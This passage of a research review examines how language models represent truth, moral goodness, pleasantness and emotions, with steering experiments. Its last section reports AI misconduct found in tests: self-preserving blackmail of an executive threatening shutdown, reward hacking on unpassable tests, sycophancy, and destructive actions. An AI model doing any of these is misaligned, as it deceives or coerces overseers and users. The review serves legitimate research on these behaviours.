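Ying and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model in which any group of datasets can share directions. Directions shared by three to six datasets received the most weight, and one example they give is a group of ethical, definitional and logical truth. They say this mathematically validates their view that truth is a patchwork. That claim is too strong, because the fitting method penalizes the total number of directions. A direction shared by five datasets adds no more to the penalty than one used by a single dataset, so the method favours sharing from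 the start.

### Steering and post-training

To test whether the directions affect a model's answers, the team used them to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one dataset increased the difference by 0.05 on average, which raised the odds of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by about 5 per cent. The general direction reduced the difference by 0.07, which lowered those odds by about 7 per cent. Both effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer.

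Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did harm because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. This is plausible, since the test covered only facts, but that also means the experiment can't show whether a factual direction or the ethical direction changes a model's moral verdicts.

They also compared base models with their post-trained versions. In the base versions of the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies. After post-training, the scores were 0.62 and 0.59. The researchers suggest that post-training makes models represent sycophancy less like other kinds of falsehood, which might help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic.

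The evidence for this is fairly weak. In the Qwen models, the directions moved apart only when the team used a probe with a stronger penalty on large weights (heavier regularization). Each model also had its own probe, so the differences in score may come from the probes rather than the models. Jayabahu shows that refitting a probe can change its scores a lot even when the model stays the same. He gave one model 14 system prompts and tested truth probes on trials where it should deceive. Probes refitted for each prompt scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe never scored below 0.875. The Qwen comparison is also about sycophancy, so it doesn't test whether post-training brings ethical truth closer to factual truth.

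### What does the ethical probe detect?

The transfer to ethical items could come from something other than truth, such as pleasantness, social approval or the fact that many good acts involve honesty. How plausible this is depends on how the dataset combines acts with verdicts. Since the paper describes the items as true or false statements, an item presumably counts as true when the verdict fits the act:

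| Act | "This is wrong." | "This is not wrong." |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a jury the correct information | False | True |
| Lying to a jury | True | False |

If all four combinations are equally common, a probe that detects only whether an act is pleasant, approved of or honest will score 0.5, because it rates both verdicts on an act the same. A probe that only rates lenient verdicts higher will also score 0.5, because it will classify the verdicts on every good act correctly and those on every bad act incorrectly. None of these confounds could then explain good transfer.

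But Ying and colleagues do not report in the appendix how often each combination occurs. If instead the assistant always gives the correct verdict and the label records whether the act is acceptable, every reply is true, and a probe for factual truth should score about 0.5. In that case, good transfer would be evidence that truth overlaps with moral acceptability. Separate scores for good and bad acts would help show which design they used.

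Even in the crossed design, the correct verdict is also the one that most people would give and to which the model would assign a high probability. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), which reuses the dataset, describes the ethical items as concerning whether an act is "broadly recognised as ethical". Common belief and likelihood are therefore possible confounds, as they are for factual probes.

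Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, provide some evidence that the outputs of both truth and morality probes depend on whether the model's persona would endorse a statement. They trained one probe on true and false claims based on Wikipedia and another on acceptable and unacceptable acts, avoiding controversial topics. They then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and tested the probes on controversial statements. For factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the truth probe's median probability of "true" was 98 per cent under the liberal persona and well below 50 per cent under the conservative one. For moral positions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" across three kinds of probe was 3 to 21 per cent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 per cent under the conservative one.

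A model may therefore represent both true claims and acceptable acts partly as things its current character would endorse, and that could be enough for a probe to transfer between them. However, the personas barely affected accuracy on uncontroversial items, with one exception among the truth probes. The most direct test of overlap would have been to try the truth probe on the acts and the morality probe on the factual claims, but the team did neither.

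Alternatively, the probes may detect a general representation of meeting a standard. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens. In 14 models, they identified the ten heads that most affected moral judgements. These heads were about equally important for judgements of prudence, manners, taste and the quality of evidence. They also tested 400 scenarios from ETHICS, the source of Ying and colleagues' ethical items. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between a model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. If models judge a theft and a badly supported conclusion with the same components, moral and factual correctness could share a representation of meeting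 a standard. But the experiment did not test whether models also use these heads to recognize true statements, which is different from judging evidence.

### Controls and explicit moral claims

Several controls would help to distinguish these explanations:

- **Acts without verdicts.** A researcher could apply a factual truth probe to descriptions of acts alone. If it scored kind acts above cruel ones, truth would overlap with goodness itself, or at least with pleasantness.
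- **Acts unrelated to honesty.** Telling a jury the truth is both a moral act and an act of saying something true. Acts such as returning a wallet or kicking a dog avoid this problem.
- **Other verdicts on the same acts.** "This is rude" and "This is illegal" can also be correct or incorrect. If a factual probe works equally well on these, its success on "This is wrong" has nothing to do with morality in particular.
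- **Unexpected verdicts.** The prompt could tell the model to give wrong moral verdicts, as von Klinski and colleagues did with factual answers. A probe that still scores the correct verdicts higher is not just detecting what the model expects to say.
- **Approval without endorsement.** "Most people thought this was acceptable" can be true of an act that was wrong. Comparing such statements with plain moral verdicts would separate social approval from moral judgement.

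No published experiment seems to apply a direction learned from facts to a wide range of explicit moral claims, such as "It is wrong to break a promise for fun". Ying and colleagues come closest, but they always use the same short sentence, "This is wrong". Sadiekh and colleagues used a more varied set of harmful and safe statements, but they trained their probes on those statements rather than on plain facts.

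Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims state facts. Moral realists think that they do, and that some are true whatever anyone believes. Expressivists think that "Stealing is wrong" mainly expresses an attitude, such as disapproval. Neither view strictly predicts a probe result, though a realist might expect a model to represent correct moral claims much as it represents other facts, and an expressivist might expect them to be closer to expressions of approval and disapproval. Many expressivists accept that people can properly call moral claims true, and a model trained on human text could learn that usage whether or not moral facts exist. Similarly, Ying and colleagues' probes for empirical truth also work on fictional statements, which is no evidence that characters such as Peter Pan exist.

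## Is moral goodness separate from pleasantness and from other kinds of value?

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2022) found an early moral direction in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They compared the model's vectors for phrases about actions. The main direction along which the vectors varied ran roughly from things people say one shouldn't do to things they say one should. The direction could also be used to rate new phrases, but a direction that separates killing from helping could equally be tracking pleasantness.

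Separating moral goodness from pleasantness or any other kind of value requires a crossed design. A well-formed sentence and an expensive watch are both good in some sense, and the studies of single words suggest that models, like people, represent many kinds of goodness along one broad evaluative dimension. Cho and colleagues have run the most thorough test of whether models confuse moral goodness with grammaticality or price.

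### Good deeds, good grammar and expensive watches

The first dataset starts with 17 first-person sentences. Seven describe good acts, seven describe bad ones, and three describe neutral ones, such as taking the elevator. Each sentence has four versions with more and more grammatical errors, so "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" becomes, at worst, "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". Morality and grammar therefore vary independently across the 68 sentences. A second set of 68 keeps the grammar correct and adds an object at one of four price levels. In the kidney sentence, the object is a nurse's watch, which ranges from a $25 Casio to a $39,500 Patek Philippe.

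People easily separated morality from grammar. One group of native English speakers rated the first set for morality and another rated it for grammaticality, and the correlation between their average ratings was 0.05. Many open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did not keep the two apart. The correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.39 in Qwen2.5 72B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". The sentence has no errors, and people gave it 8.22. The model gave 9.29 to a sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water, which contains an error and got 4.95 from people.

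Qwen2.5 7B was even worse at judging prices. Its price ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with its moral ratings, but only 0.30 with the logarithm of the actual price. Because morality and price are almost uncorrelated in these sentences, the ratio of these correlations suggests that morality counted roughly 2.4 times as much as price in the price ratings. The same calculation suggests that morality counted about 0.6 times as much as grammar in the grammar ratings.

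The comparison with people is weaker for price because nobody rated the objects, so the human figure of 0.05 for this set is the correlation between moral ratings of the acts and the objects' retail prices. It seems safe to assume that people would not value a wall clock much less because someone was selling counterfeit medicine next to it, but the experiment does not test this.

Moral content affected how Qwen2.5 7B rated grammar and price, but bad grammar and cheap objects did not lower its moral ratings. Those ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings, 0.06 with grammaticality and 0.00 with price. The other models showed the same pattern.

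One weakness is that morality varies only between the 17 acts, so the four versions of each sentence are not independent evidence of morality's influence. The significance tests treat all 68 sentences as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty of the smaller correlations, such as 0.24 for price in Mistral Small 24B.

### Which models confuse them?

Several recent large models show almost no confusion in their ratings. The table gives some of Cho and colleagues' results. A model that kept the kinds of value apart would score close to 0 in the first two columns of numbers and close to 1 in the last.

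| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
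| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.96 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B also gave clean ratings. Size does not explain the difference, since GPT-OSS 20B did well and the much larger Qwen3 235B did not. Across all models, parameter count had almost no correlation with the strength of the effect (0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price). Models from the same family tended to be similar, which suggests that how developers train a model matters more.

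When Cho and colleagues told the models to reason step by step about each sentence before scoring it, most of the effect disappeared. None of the 11 models that had mixed morality with grammar still did so to a significant degree, while 4 of the 19 that had mixed morality with price still did. Some of the models with clean ratings, including GPT-OSS, are designed to reason before they answer. If they did so here, their good scores may be due to reasoning that corrects the confusion rather than to cleaner internal representations.

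Some models may have mistakenly rated the value of the act instead of the object. That would explain why the correlation between OLMo 3.1 32B's price ratings and morality fell from 0.89 to 0.01 when the prompt defined economic value as the object's market price. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same definition raised the correlation in Gemma 3 4B from 0.89 to 0.95.

Adding examples of scored sentences to the prompt made the confusion with grammar worse in 10 of the 11 models. The example with the highest grammar score described children playing happily in a garden, so the examples may have suggested that pleasant sentences deserve high scores.

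### Is the effect about morality or pleasantness?

A model might give a bad act a low grammar score because the act is unusual, unpleasant or wrong. Cho and colleagues tested the first possibility using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity correlated at −0.59 with grammar ratings but only −0.15 with moral ratings. Rarity does not explain the link between the two ratings in this model, because they still correlated at 0.49 after the researchers adjusted for perplexity, and at 0.40 on new versions of the sentences chosen to have similar perplexity at every level of grammar.

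To test pleasantness, the team wrote 17 scenes with no moral content, some pleasant, such as sinking into a hot bath on a cold day, and others unpleasant, such as finding a dead rat behind a cupboard. They combined these scenes with grammatical errors and with objects of different prices, as they had with the acts. They compared how strongly pleasantness and morality affected the ratings in the models that had shown the original effect. Across 30 combinations of model and task, the average correlation was 0.28 for pleasantness and 0.48 for morality.

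Those averages combine grammar and price, for which the results differ. Pleasantness had an average correlation of 0.18 with grammar, compared with 0.37 for morality, and the correlation was significant in only 1 of 11 models. For price, it was significant in 8 of 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, pleasantness had a correlation of 0.85 with price ratings, compared with 0.73 for morality. The most striking result in the original experiment may therefore have little to do with morality in particular.

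The control probably understates the role of pleasantness in the other models too. A dead rat is unpleasant, but much less so than an attack on a crowded venue or the theft of an elderly patient's medication. If pleasantness varies less among the neutral scenes than among the moral ones, pleasantness should correlate less with grammar or price ratings, even in a model that responds only to pleasantness.

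A further experiment comes closer to separating pleasantness from morality. Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of the two were almost perfectly correlated in the original sentences, so the team wrote new scenarios that put good acts in unpleasant circumstances and bad acts in pleasant ones. In one, a market trader has a terrible morning but runs after an old man to return the money he overpaid. In another, the trader sells out by noon and keeps the overpayment. Claude rated the two scenes equally pleasant but the first much more moral.

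Across the new sentences, the correlation between pleasantness and morality was 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set. Qwen2.5 7B gave higher grammar scores to sentences about morally better acts, with a correlation of 0.38, which fell to 0.30 after adjusting for pleasantness. The correlation between morality and price scores was 0.45 before the adjustment and 0.46 after.

This is the best evidence that moral content has an effect of its own. But it comes from one model, and the ratings used for the adjustment came from Claude rather than people. If those ratings measure pleasantness imperfectly, the adjustment removes only part of its influence. The effect could also arise because chat models learn in post-training to respond negatively to harmful content, which lowers whatever score they are giving. That would be related to morality, but it would not be a confusion between kinds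 of goodness.

### Inside the models

Cho and colleagues also looked for the confusion in the models' activations. They computed a moral direction by taking the difference between the mean activations for 48 sentences about heroic acts and 48 about terrible ones. They computed a grammar direction the same way from correct and incorrect versions of ordinary sentences ("They were playing soccer last night"), and a price direction from expensive and cheap things, such as a superyacht and an inflatable pool float. They then measured where each crossed sentence fell along each direction.

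In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between sentences' positions along the moral and grammar directions peaked at 0.75, at layer 21. As with the ratings, morality and grammar both affected a sentence's position along the grammar direction, but only morality affected its position along the moral direction. A confound in the examples is unlikely to explain this, because the correct and incorrect sentences used to find the grammar direction describe the same morally neutral events.

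The paper describes the directions as very close to one another, but a high correlation between positions does not require that. These sentences range from saving a child to mass murder, so they may vary much more along the moral axis than along the grammar axis. Suppose that morality varies k times as much as grammar and that the two axes are perpendicular. A grammar direction that has a cosine of c with the moral axis then gives positions whose correlation with morality is

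ck / √(1 − c² + c²k²)

For k = 5 and c = 0.1, this is 0.45. A grammar score can therefore depend heavily on morality even when the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

The results for price are harder to interpret. In the early layers of Qwen2.5 7B, morally better acts were further towards the expensive end of the price direction, with a correlation of 0.37. In the middle layers the correlation reversed, reaching −0.80 at layer 17. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed similar reversals. Qwen still rated objects in immoral scenes as cheaper in its final output, so the price direction in its middle layers can't straightforwardly explain those ratings.

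The team replaced branded items with generic ones ("Banksy painting" became "famous painting") and found the price direction again. Its peak correlations with morality were between 0.38 and 0.95 in the three models, so brand familiarity does not explain the correlation.

The team compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions to find out when the overlap arises. They used only activations, because base models are poor at giving ratings. Moral positions correlated significantly with both grammar and price positions in both versions of all three models, so post-training can't be the only cause of the overlap. In Qwen2.5 7B, the base and tuned versions were statistically indistinguishable in the layers that mattered most for behaviour.

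In Mistral Small 24B, however, the correlations for the two versions differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price at the layers compared. Correlations can differ by more than 1 only if one is positive and the other negative. Post-training therefore seems to have reversed the sign of an existing overlap, not just strengthened it.

### Reversing the moral direction

If moral content interferes with judgements of grammar and price, suppressing it should make those judgements more accurate. Cho and colleagues found that ordinary ablation, which subtracts the moral component once, did not reliably disrupt even the models' moral ratings, so they subtracted it twice to reverse it. In Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered the correlation with people's moral ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. At the most effective layer, it also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and actual prices from about 0.20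 to 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved, and the results were similar in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B. The reversal did not affect ratings of animal sizes, the temperatures of US states or the wetness of weather.

It is not obvious why reversing the moral component should help. Suppose a price rating is

p + (a + b)m

where p is the actual price and m is the morality of the scene, both with variance 1 and uncorrelated. The part am reaches the rating through the direction the researchers found, and bm reaches it by other routes. Ablation leaves p + bm, and reversal leaves p + (b − a)m.

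If all the interference passes through the direction (a = 2, b = 0), the correlation with price is 0.45 at the start, 1 after ablation and 0.45 again after reversal, because reversal would only make the model overvalue objects in immoral scenes. If half of the interference takes another route (a = b = 1), the correlations are 0.45, 0.71 and 1. The improvement from reversal therefore suggests that the direction captures only part of what the model represents about morality. This agrees with the team's suggestion that models may represent morality redundantly.

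The experiment is good evidence that moral content causes some of the errors. It is weaker evidence about whether the price direction matters, because reversing that direction did not change the price ratings. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the ratings already being so poor that they had little room to get worse. Another possible reason is that the model does not use this direction when it rates prices.

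### Moral and non-moral verdicts

Grammar and price are quite unlike morality, so a model that separates morality from them could still fail to separate it from more similar kinds of value, such as good manners or good sense. Liga and colleagues studied these more similar kinds in 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their work on attention heads, described earlier, is part of a broader comparison between moral and other verdicts.

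They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a few words, with one version better than the other. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, confirmed 227 pairs:

- 80 moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child
- 107 pairs involving another standard (prudence, manners, taste or evidence), such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party
- 40 descriptive pairs in which nobody's conduct is at issue, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought

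Each prompt ended in "is" or "is morally", and the model predicted the next word. The prompt's score was the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "good" and "justified", minus the total probability of 14 negative words.

To measure an attention head's role, the researchers ran the worse version of a phrase with that head's output copied from the better version, and recorded how far the verdict moved. With "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads selected for moral verdicts accounted for the same share of the total movement on moral pairs as on pairs involving other standards (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, their share was slightly smaller on moral pairs (a ratio of 0.90). With "morally" in the prompt, replacing these heads' output with its average lowered the models' preference for the better version by a median of 23 per cent on moral pairs and 28 per cent on the others.

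Liga and colleagues also found what they call a stance direction, the difference of means between the acceptable and unacceptable versions of the pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Adding it three quarters of the way through the model made verdicts more positive for every kind of pair, including moral ones, in all 14 models. A direction made from moral pairs alone had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94 with one made from the other normative pairs.

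The stance direction also affected descriptive verdicts, so it is not specific to judging conduct. The ten heads gave a similar result on 58 added pairs about good and bad luck, such as winning or losing a village raffle. In prompts without "morally", they accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about prudence or manners. The models therefore seem to use some of the same components to judge that mocking a child is bad and that losing a raffle is bad. This is more direct evidence of overlap with pleasantness than the comparisons with grammar and price, although language models rather than the human annotators checked the luck pairs.

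Some of this may simply reflect the answer words and the prompts. Every verdict used the same 28 answer words, so a direction that only made "good" more likely and "bad" less likely would shift every verdict. The main prompts also began with two examples, "A sunny day at the beach is good" and "A flat tire on the highway is bad", which encourage a general judgement of pleasantness.

The team addressed some of these concerns by testing the heads further. The heads' effect persisted when the prompt contained only the phrase and "is", without the examples. When models had to choose between the two versions by answering "A" or "B", removing the heads still lowered the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random heads. But only 6 of the 14 models showed a larger drop from removing these heads than from removing any of the random sets the team tried.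 Some of the shared machinery may therefore produce words of praise and blame rather than determine what deserves them.

The models also represent what makes moral pairs different. When given a few examples and asked to complete "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' category for 81 to 92 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. To test whether this information affects verdicts, Liga and colleagues removed or replaced a direction associated with moral words in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. This weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the models, and affected other pairs less or not at all.

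They also wrote 23 sets of twins, which describe the same harm done either to someone else or to oneself. One set contrasts driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt with driving off without fastening one's own. The verdict was more sensitive to harm to others in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less sensitive in none.

A separate result should make researchers cautious about calling a feature "moral". Many of the sparse-autoencoder features that appeared to detect moral content mainly detected the word "morally". When the prompt ended with that word, they were 70 to 99 per cent as active for phrases about harvests and strawberries as for phrases about moral acts. Without the word, they were barely active even for moral acts.

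The study has other limits. The models completed raw text, even those tuned for chat, so the results may not apply to conversation. The phrases were short and in English, and the ten heads accounted for at most about a quarter of the preference in the main tests. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, is much smaller than the ones that gave the cleanest ratings in Cho and colleagues' experiment.

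### Kinds of moral concern

Morality may have several parts. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each foundation, mainly on OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each probe learned to tell sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic.

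The average cosine between the six directions was 0.26 at layer 7. Reblitz-Richardson also trained six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, about what random directions would give. The directions for the moral foundations therefore overlap, but they are far from a single direction. The pattern was similar in a 7-billion-parameter model and in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each token. All three models come from the same developer.

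The shared part appears early in training. In an untrained OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine was 0.06. It rose to 0.34 after 5,000 training steps and then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, which may mean the model first learned a broad moral category and then learned to distinguish the kinds within it. This was a base model, so the shared part does not depend on reward from post-training.

The difference between the average cosine of the moral probes (0.26) and that of the non-moral probes (0.013) is less informative than it looks, because care and fairness are both kinds of moral concern, while there is no reason to expect tense and topic to have much in common. A fairer comparison would use six related categories, such as six sports or six kinds of illness. The average cosine also depends heavily on the choice of neutral sentences. For the non-moral probes it was 0.53, twice the moral figure,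 when they all used the same neutral sentences instead of a matched set for each.

Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part could be emotional intensity, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more emotional than neutral ones. Probes for emotionally charged but non-moral content would help settle this. The result also concerns moral relevance more than moral goodness. A probe that separates moral sentences from neutral ones may respond the same way to loyalty and betrayal. It shows how a model represents whether something is a moral matter, while Cho and colleagues' direction separates good acts from bad ones.

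Psychologists often group care, fairness and liberty as concerns about individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns about groups. The directions did not follow this division. Care most often grouped with sanctity, perhaps because both involve protecting something. But there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the statistical test could not have reached the usual significance threshold with any data.

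Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as whether a nurse should break the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for those two foundations accounted for about 12 per cent of a dilemma's direction, compared with about 4 per cent for unrelated foundations. A dilemma's direction is therefore partly a combination of its two foundations, but most of it is something else, which may include differences in writing style.

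In January 2026, Yu and colleagues also traced moral foundations inside language models. According to Liga and colleagues, Yu's team used directions, sparse-autoencoder features and steering in 14 models, and compared moral foundations with social norms. Liga's team considers the findings compatible with its own because they place moral content in directions and features rather than in components used only for morality.

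### One evaluative axis or several?

These results have two possible explanations. A model could have one general axis from good to bad, with smaller parts that distinguish moral goodness from good manners or good luck. Or it could have a separate axis for each kind of value, and these axes could interfere with one another when the model produces an answer.

Liga and colleagues' results suggest a general axis for conduct and for events that affect people. Moral and non-moral verdicts depend on many of the same attention heads, and one direction shifts them all. Some parts are specific to morality, but removing them changes moral verdicts by only a few per cent. The main doubt is how much of the overlap between moral and non-moral verdicts comes simply from the answer words.

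Grammar and price fit the second explanation better. If a model rated both grammar and morality on a single axis, bad grammar should make an act seem less moral. Cho and colleagues didn't find this, though they did find that immorality makes a sentence seem less grammatical. Reversing the moral direction also made grammar ratings more accurate, which would be surprising if both ratings depended on the same axis. The model seems to have separate information about grammar, which moral content distorts.

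The two explanations may each be right about different kinds of value. A model could have a broad axis for whether events and actions are good or bad, which influences separate representations of grammar and price. Reblitz-Richardson's cosines are consistent with this but do not test it, because the directions they compare represent whether text has moral content, not whether that content is good. Cho's team suspects that an overlap between kinds of value also underlies emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code also give malicious advice.

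Unpleasant scenes in which nobody has done anything wrong, such as one with a dead rat, are a problem for this combined account. If a broad axis influences grammar ratings, these scenes should lower them, but they had no significant effect in 10 of 11 models. Everyday unpleasantness may be too mild to affect the ratings, or moral content may have an influence that pleasantness lacks. An experiment could test this by adding the stance direction from the pairs about manners and prudence while a model rates grammar. If sentences about raffles and parties then received higher grammar scores, the interference would come from a general representation of good and bad. If only a direction made from moral acts had this effect, the interference would be specific to morality.

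## Does steering a model's emotion directions change its honesty and moral conduct?

If a model has a broad axis from bad to good, pushing its activations towards the good end might make it behave better, or it might only make it more agreeable. Experiments show that steering along emotion directions can change how often a model flatters, cheats or blackmails in simulated tests. But how pleasant an emotion is does not fully predict these changes, and researchers disagree about whether the directions represent emotions at all.

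### Anthropic's emotion directions

The best-known experiments come from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues published the 171 emotion directions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier. They derived the directions from about 205,000 stories, 12 for each pairing of an emotion with one of 100 topics. They used activations only from the 50th token of each story onwards, because the emotion should be clear by then. The cleaning step removed components that together explained half the variance in the model's activations on neutral text. This made the readings less noisy but did not change the overall findings.

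The first component of the emotion vectors explained 26 per cent of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15 per cent and separated serene states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions with published human ratings, the first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

Much of this structure comes from ordinary text. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B before any post-training and found a correlation of 0.72 with valence. Even the model's initial token vectors had a correlation of 0.48. Arousal was less stable, appearing only in late layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions.

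Post-training changes emotion readings differently across models. In Claude, it raised the readings for "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" the most and lowered "spiteful" the most. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that in an open model family, post-training raised "spiteful" in the 2-billion-parameter model and lowered "reflective" in the 27-billion-parameter one.

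### Preferences, blackmail and sycophancy

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether the directions affect what Claude says it prefers. They asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, presenting each pair in both orders, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting spreadsheets 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

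For half of the activities, they then steered the tokens that named the activity, using vectors half as long as a typical activation. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would go from choosing an activity half the time to choosing it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and about 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's reading had predicted preferences before steering.

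Stated preferences therefore largely follow valence. But the team applied the vector to the words for the activity, so it may have changed Claude's interpretation of the activity rather than its preferences, much as steering "piano" towards "beautiful" made a piano seem softer.

The effects on conduct are more striking. In the blackmail test, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that a company executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Without steering, Claude blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72 per cent, while steering the opposite way lowered it to zero. Anthropic ran this test on an early snapshot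 of the model, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

The same two directions affected reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Claude received programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. Steering towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less often.

According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Anthropic study linked sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, to the positive directions "loving", "happy" and "calm". Suppressing these directions made Claude less sycophantic but also harsher. Since "calm" reduces blackmail and cheating but goes with more sycophancy, a developer could not fix all three problems by steering along that direction.

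Experiments on other models give the blackmail result some support. *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* reports that Gemma 3 12B blackmails an executive in about two-thirds of runs, and that steering along a "desperate versus calm" direction can raise or lower this rate. A direction that distinguished runs with blackmail from runs without it was much less useful for steering. The evidence from *Gemotions*, a set of emotion vectors for Gemma 4 31B, is weak. The blackmail rate was 86 per cent without steering, 82 per cent with calm added and 91 per cent with calm subtracted. These differences are small, and the high starting rate left little room for an increase.

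### Valence or particular emotions?

Comparing "desperate" with "calm" cannot show whether valence matters, because the two emotions also differ in arousal. A crossed design would add an unpleasant but subdued emotion, such as gloom, and a pleasant but intense one, such as excitement.

The results for anger suggest that valence and arousal together are not enough to predict how steering changes conduct. Anger is unpleasant and intense, like desperation, and moderate steering towards it also increased blackmail. At higher strengths, however, Claude told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its leverage. A test that counts only blackmail would record this as an improvement.

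Steering towards negative emotions can also reduce misconduct. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) cites a result from Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. When that model worked on computer tasks, steering it towards positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, and steering it towards negative ones made it stop and think. Unpleasant emotions therefore made one kind of misconduct more likely and another less likely, although in different models.

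Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, built perpendicular valence and arousal axes from 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, then measured how often Llama agreed with opinions users had stated. On questions about politics, it agreed 78 per cent of the time without steering, 61 per cent when steered towards lower arousal and 84 per cent when steered towards higher arousal. Steering arousal shifted agreement in the same directions on two other sets of questions.

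Steering valence had less consistent effects. Steering towards unpleasantness lowered agreement with the user on the political questions to 47 per cent. On questions for language researchers, agreement fell from 97 per cent to 91 per cent under unpleasant steering and 85 per cent under pleasant steering. If the political questions have two options, random answers would agree with the user half the time, so the 47 per cent could partly reflect confusion rather than independent judgement.

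Steering along one axis could also affect the other, even though the two were perpendicular. Steering towards pleasantness raised the valence of the model's text by 0.75 points on a five-point scale, but also raised its arousal by 0.49. Steering towards unpleasantness raised arousal too, by 0.22. Steering along the arousal axis barely changed valence.

Steering along the arousal axis also changed how readily models refused requests. Sun and colleagues suggest that this happens because the words that typically begin a refusal differ in valence and arousal from those that begin a helpful answer, so steering changes which words are likely to come first. They support this explanation with several experiments on refusals, but it explains the sycophancy results less well because those tests were multiple choice.

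Emotion steering can also affect cooperation. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered small models towards six emotions in scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and similar problems. The models' choices changed, but the changes were often unstable and sometimes the opposite of what research on people would predict. The steering may not always have produced the intended emotion. When the team steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asked them to name their emotional state, "anger" became the top answer at up to 29 of 88 layers, but "fear" at no more than 7.

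### Truthfulness, fairness and safety

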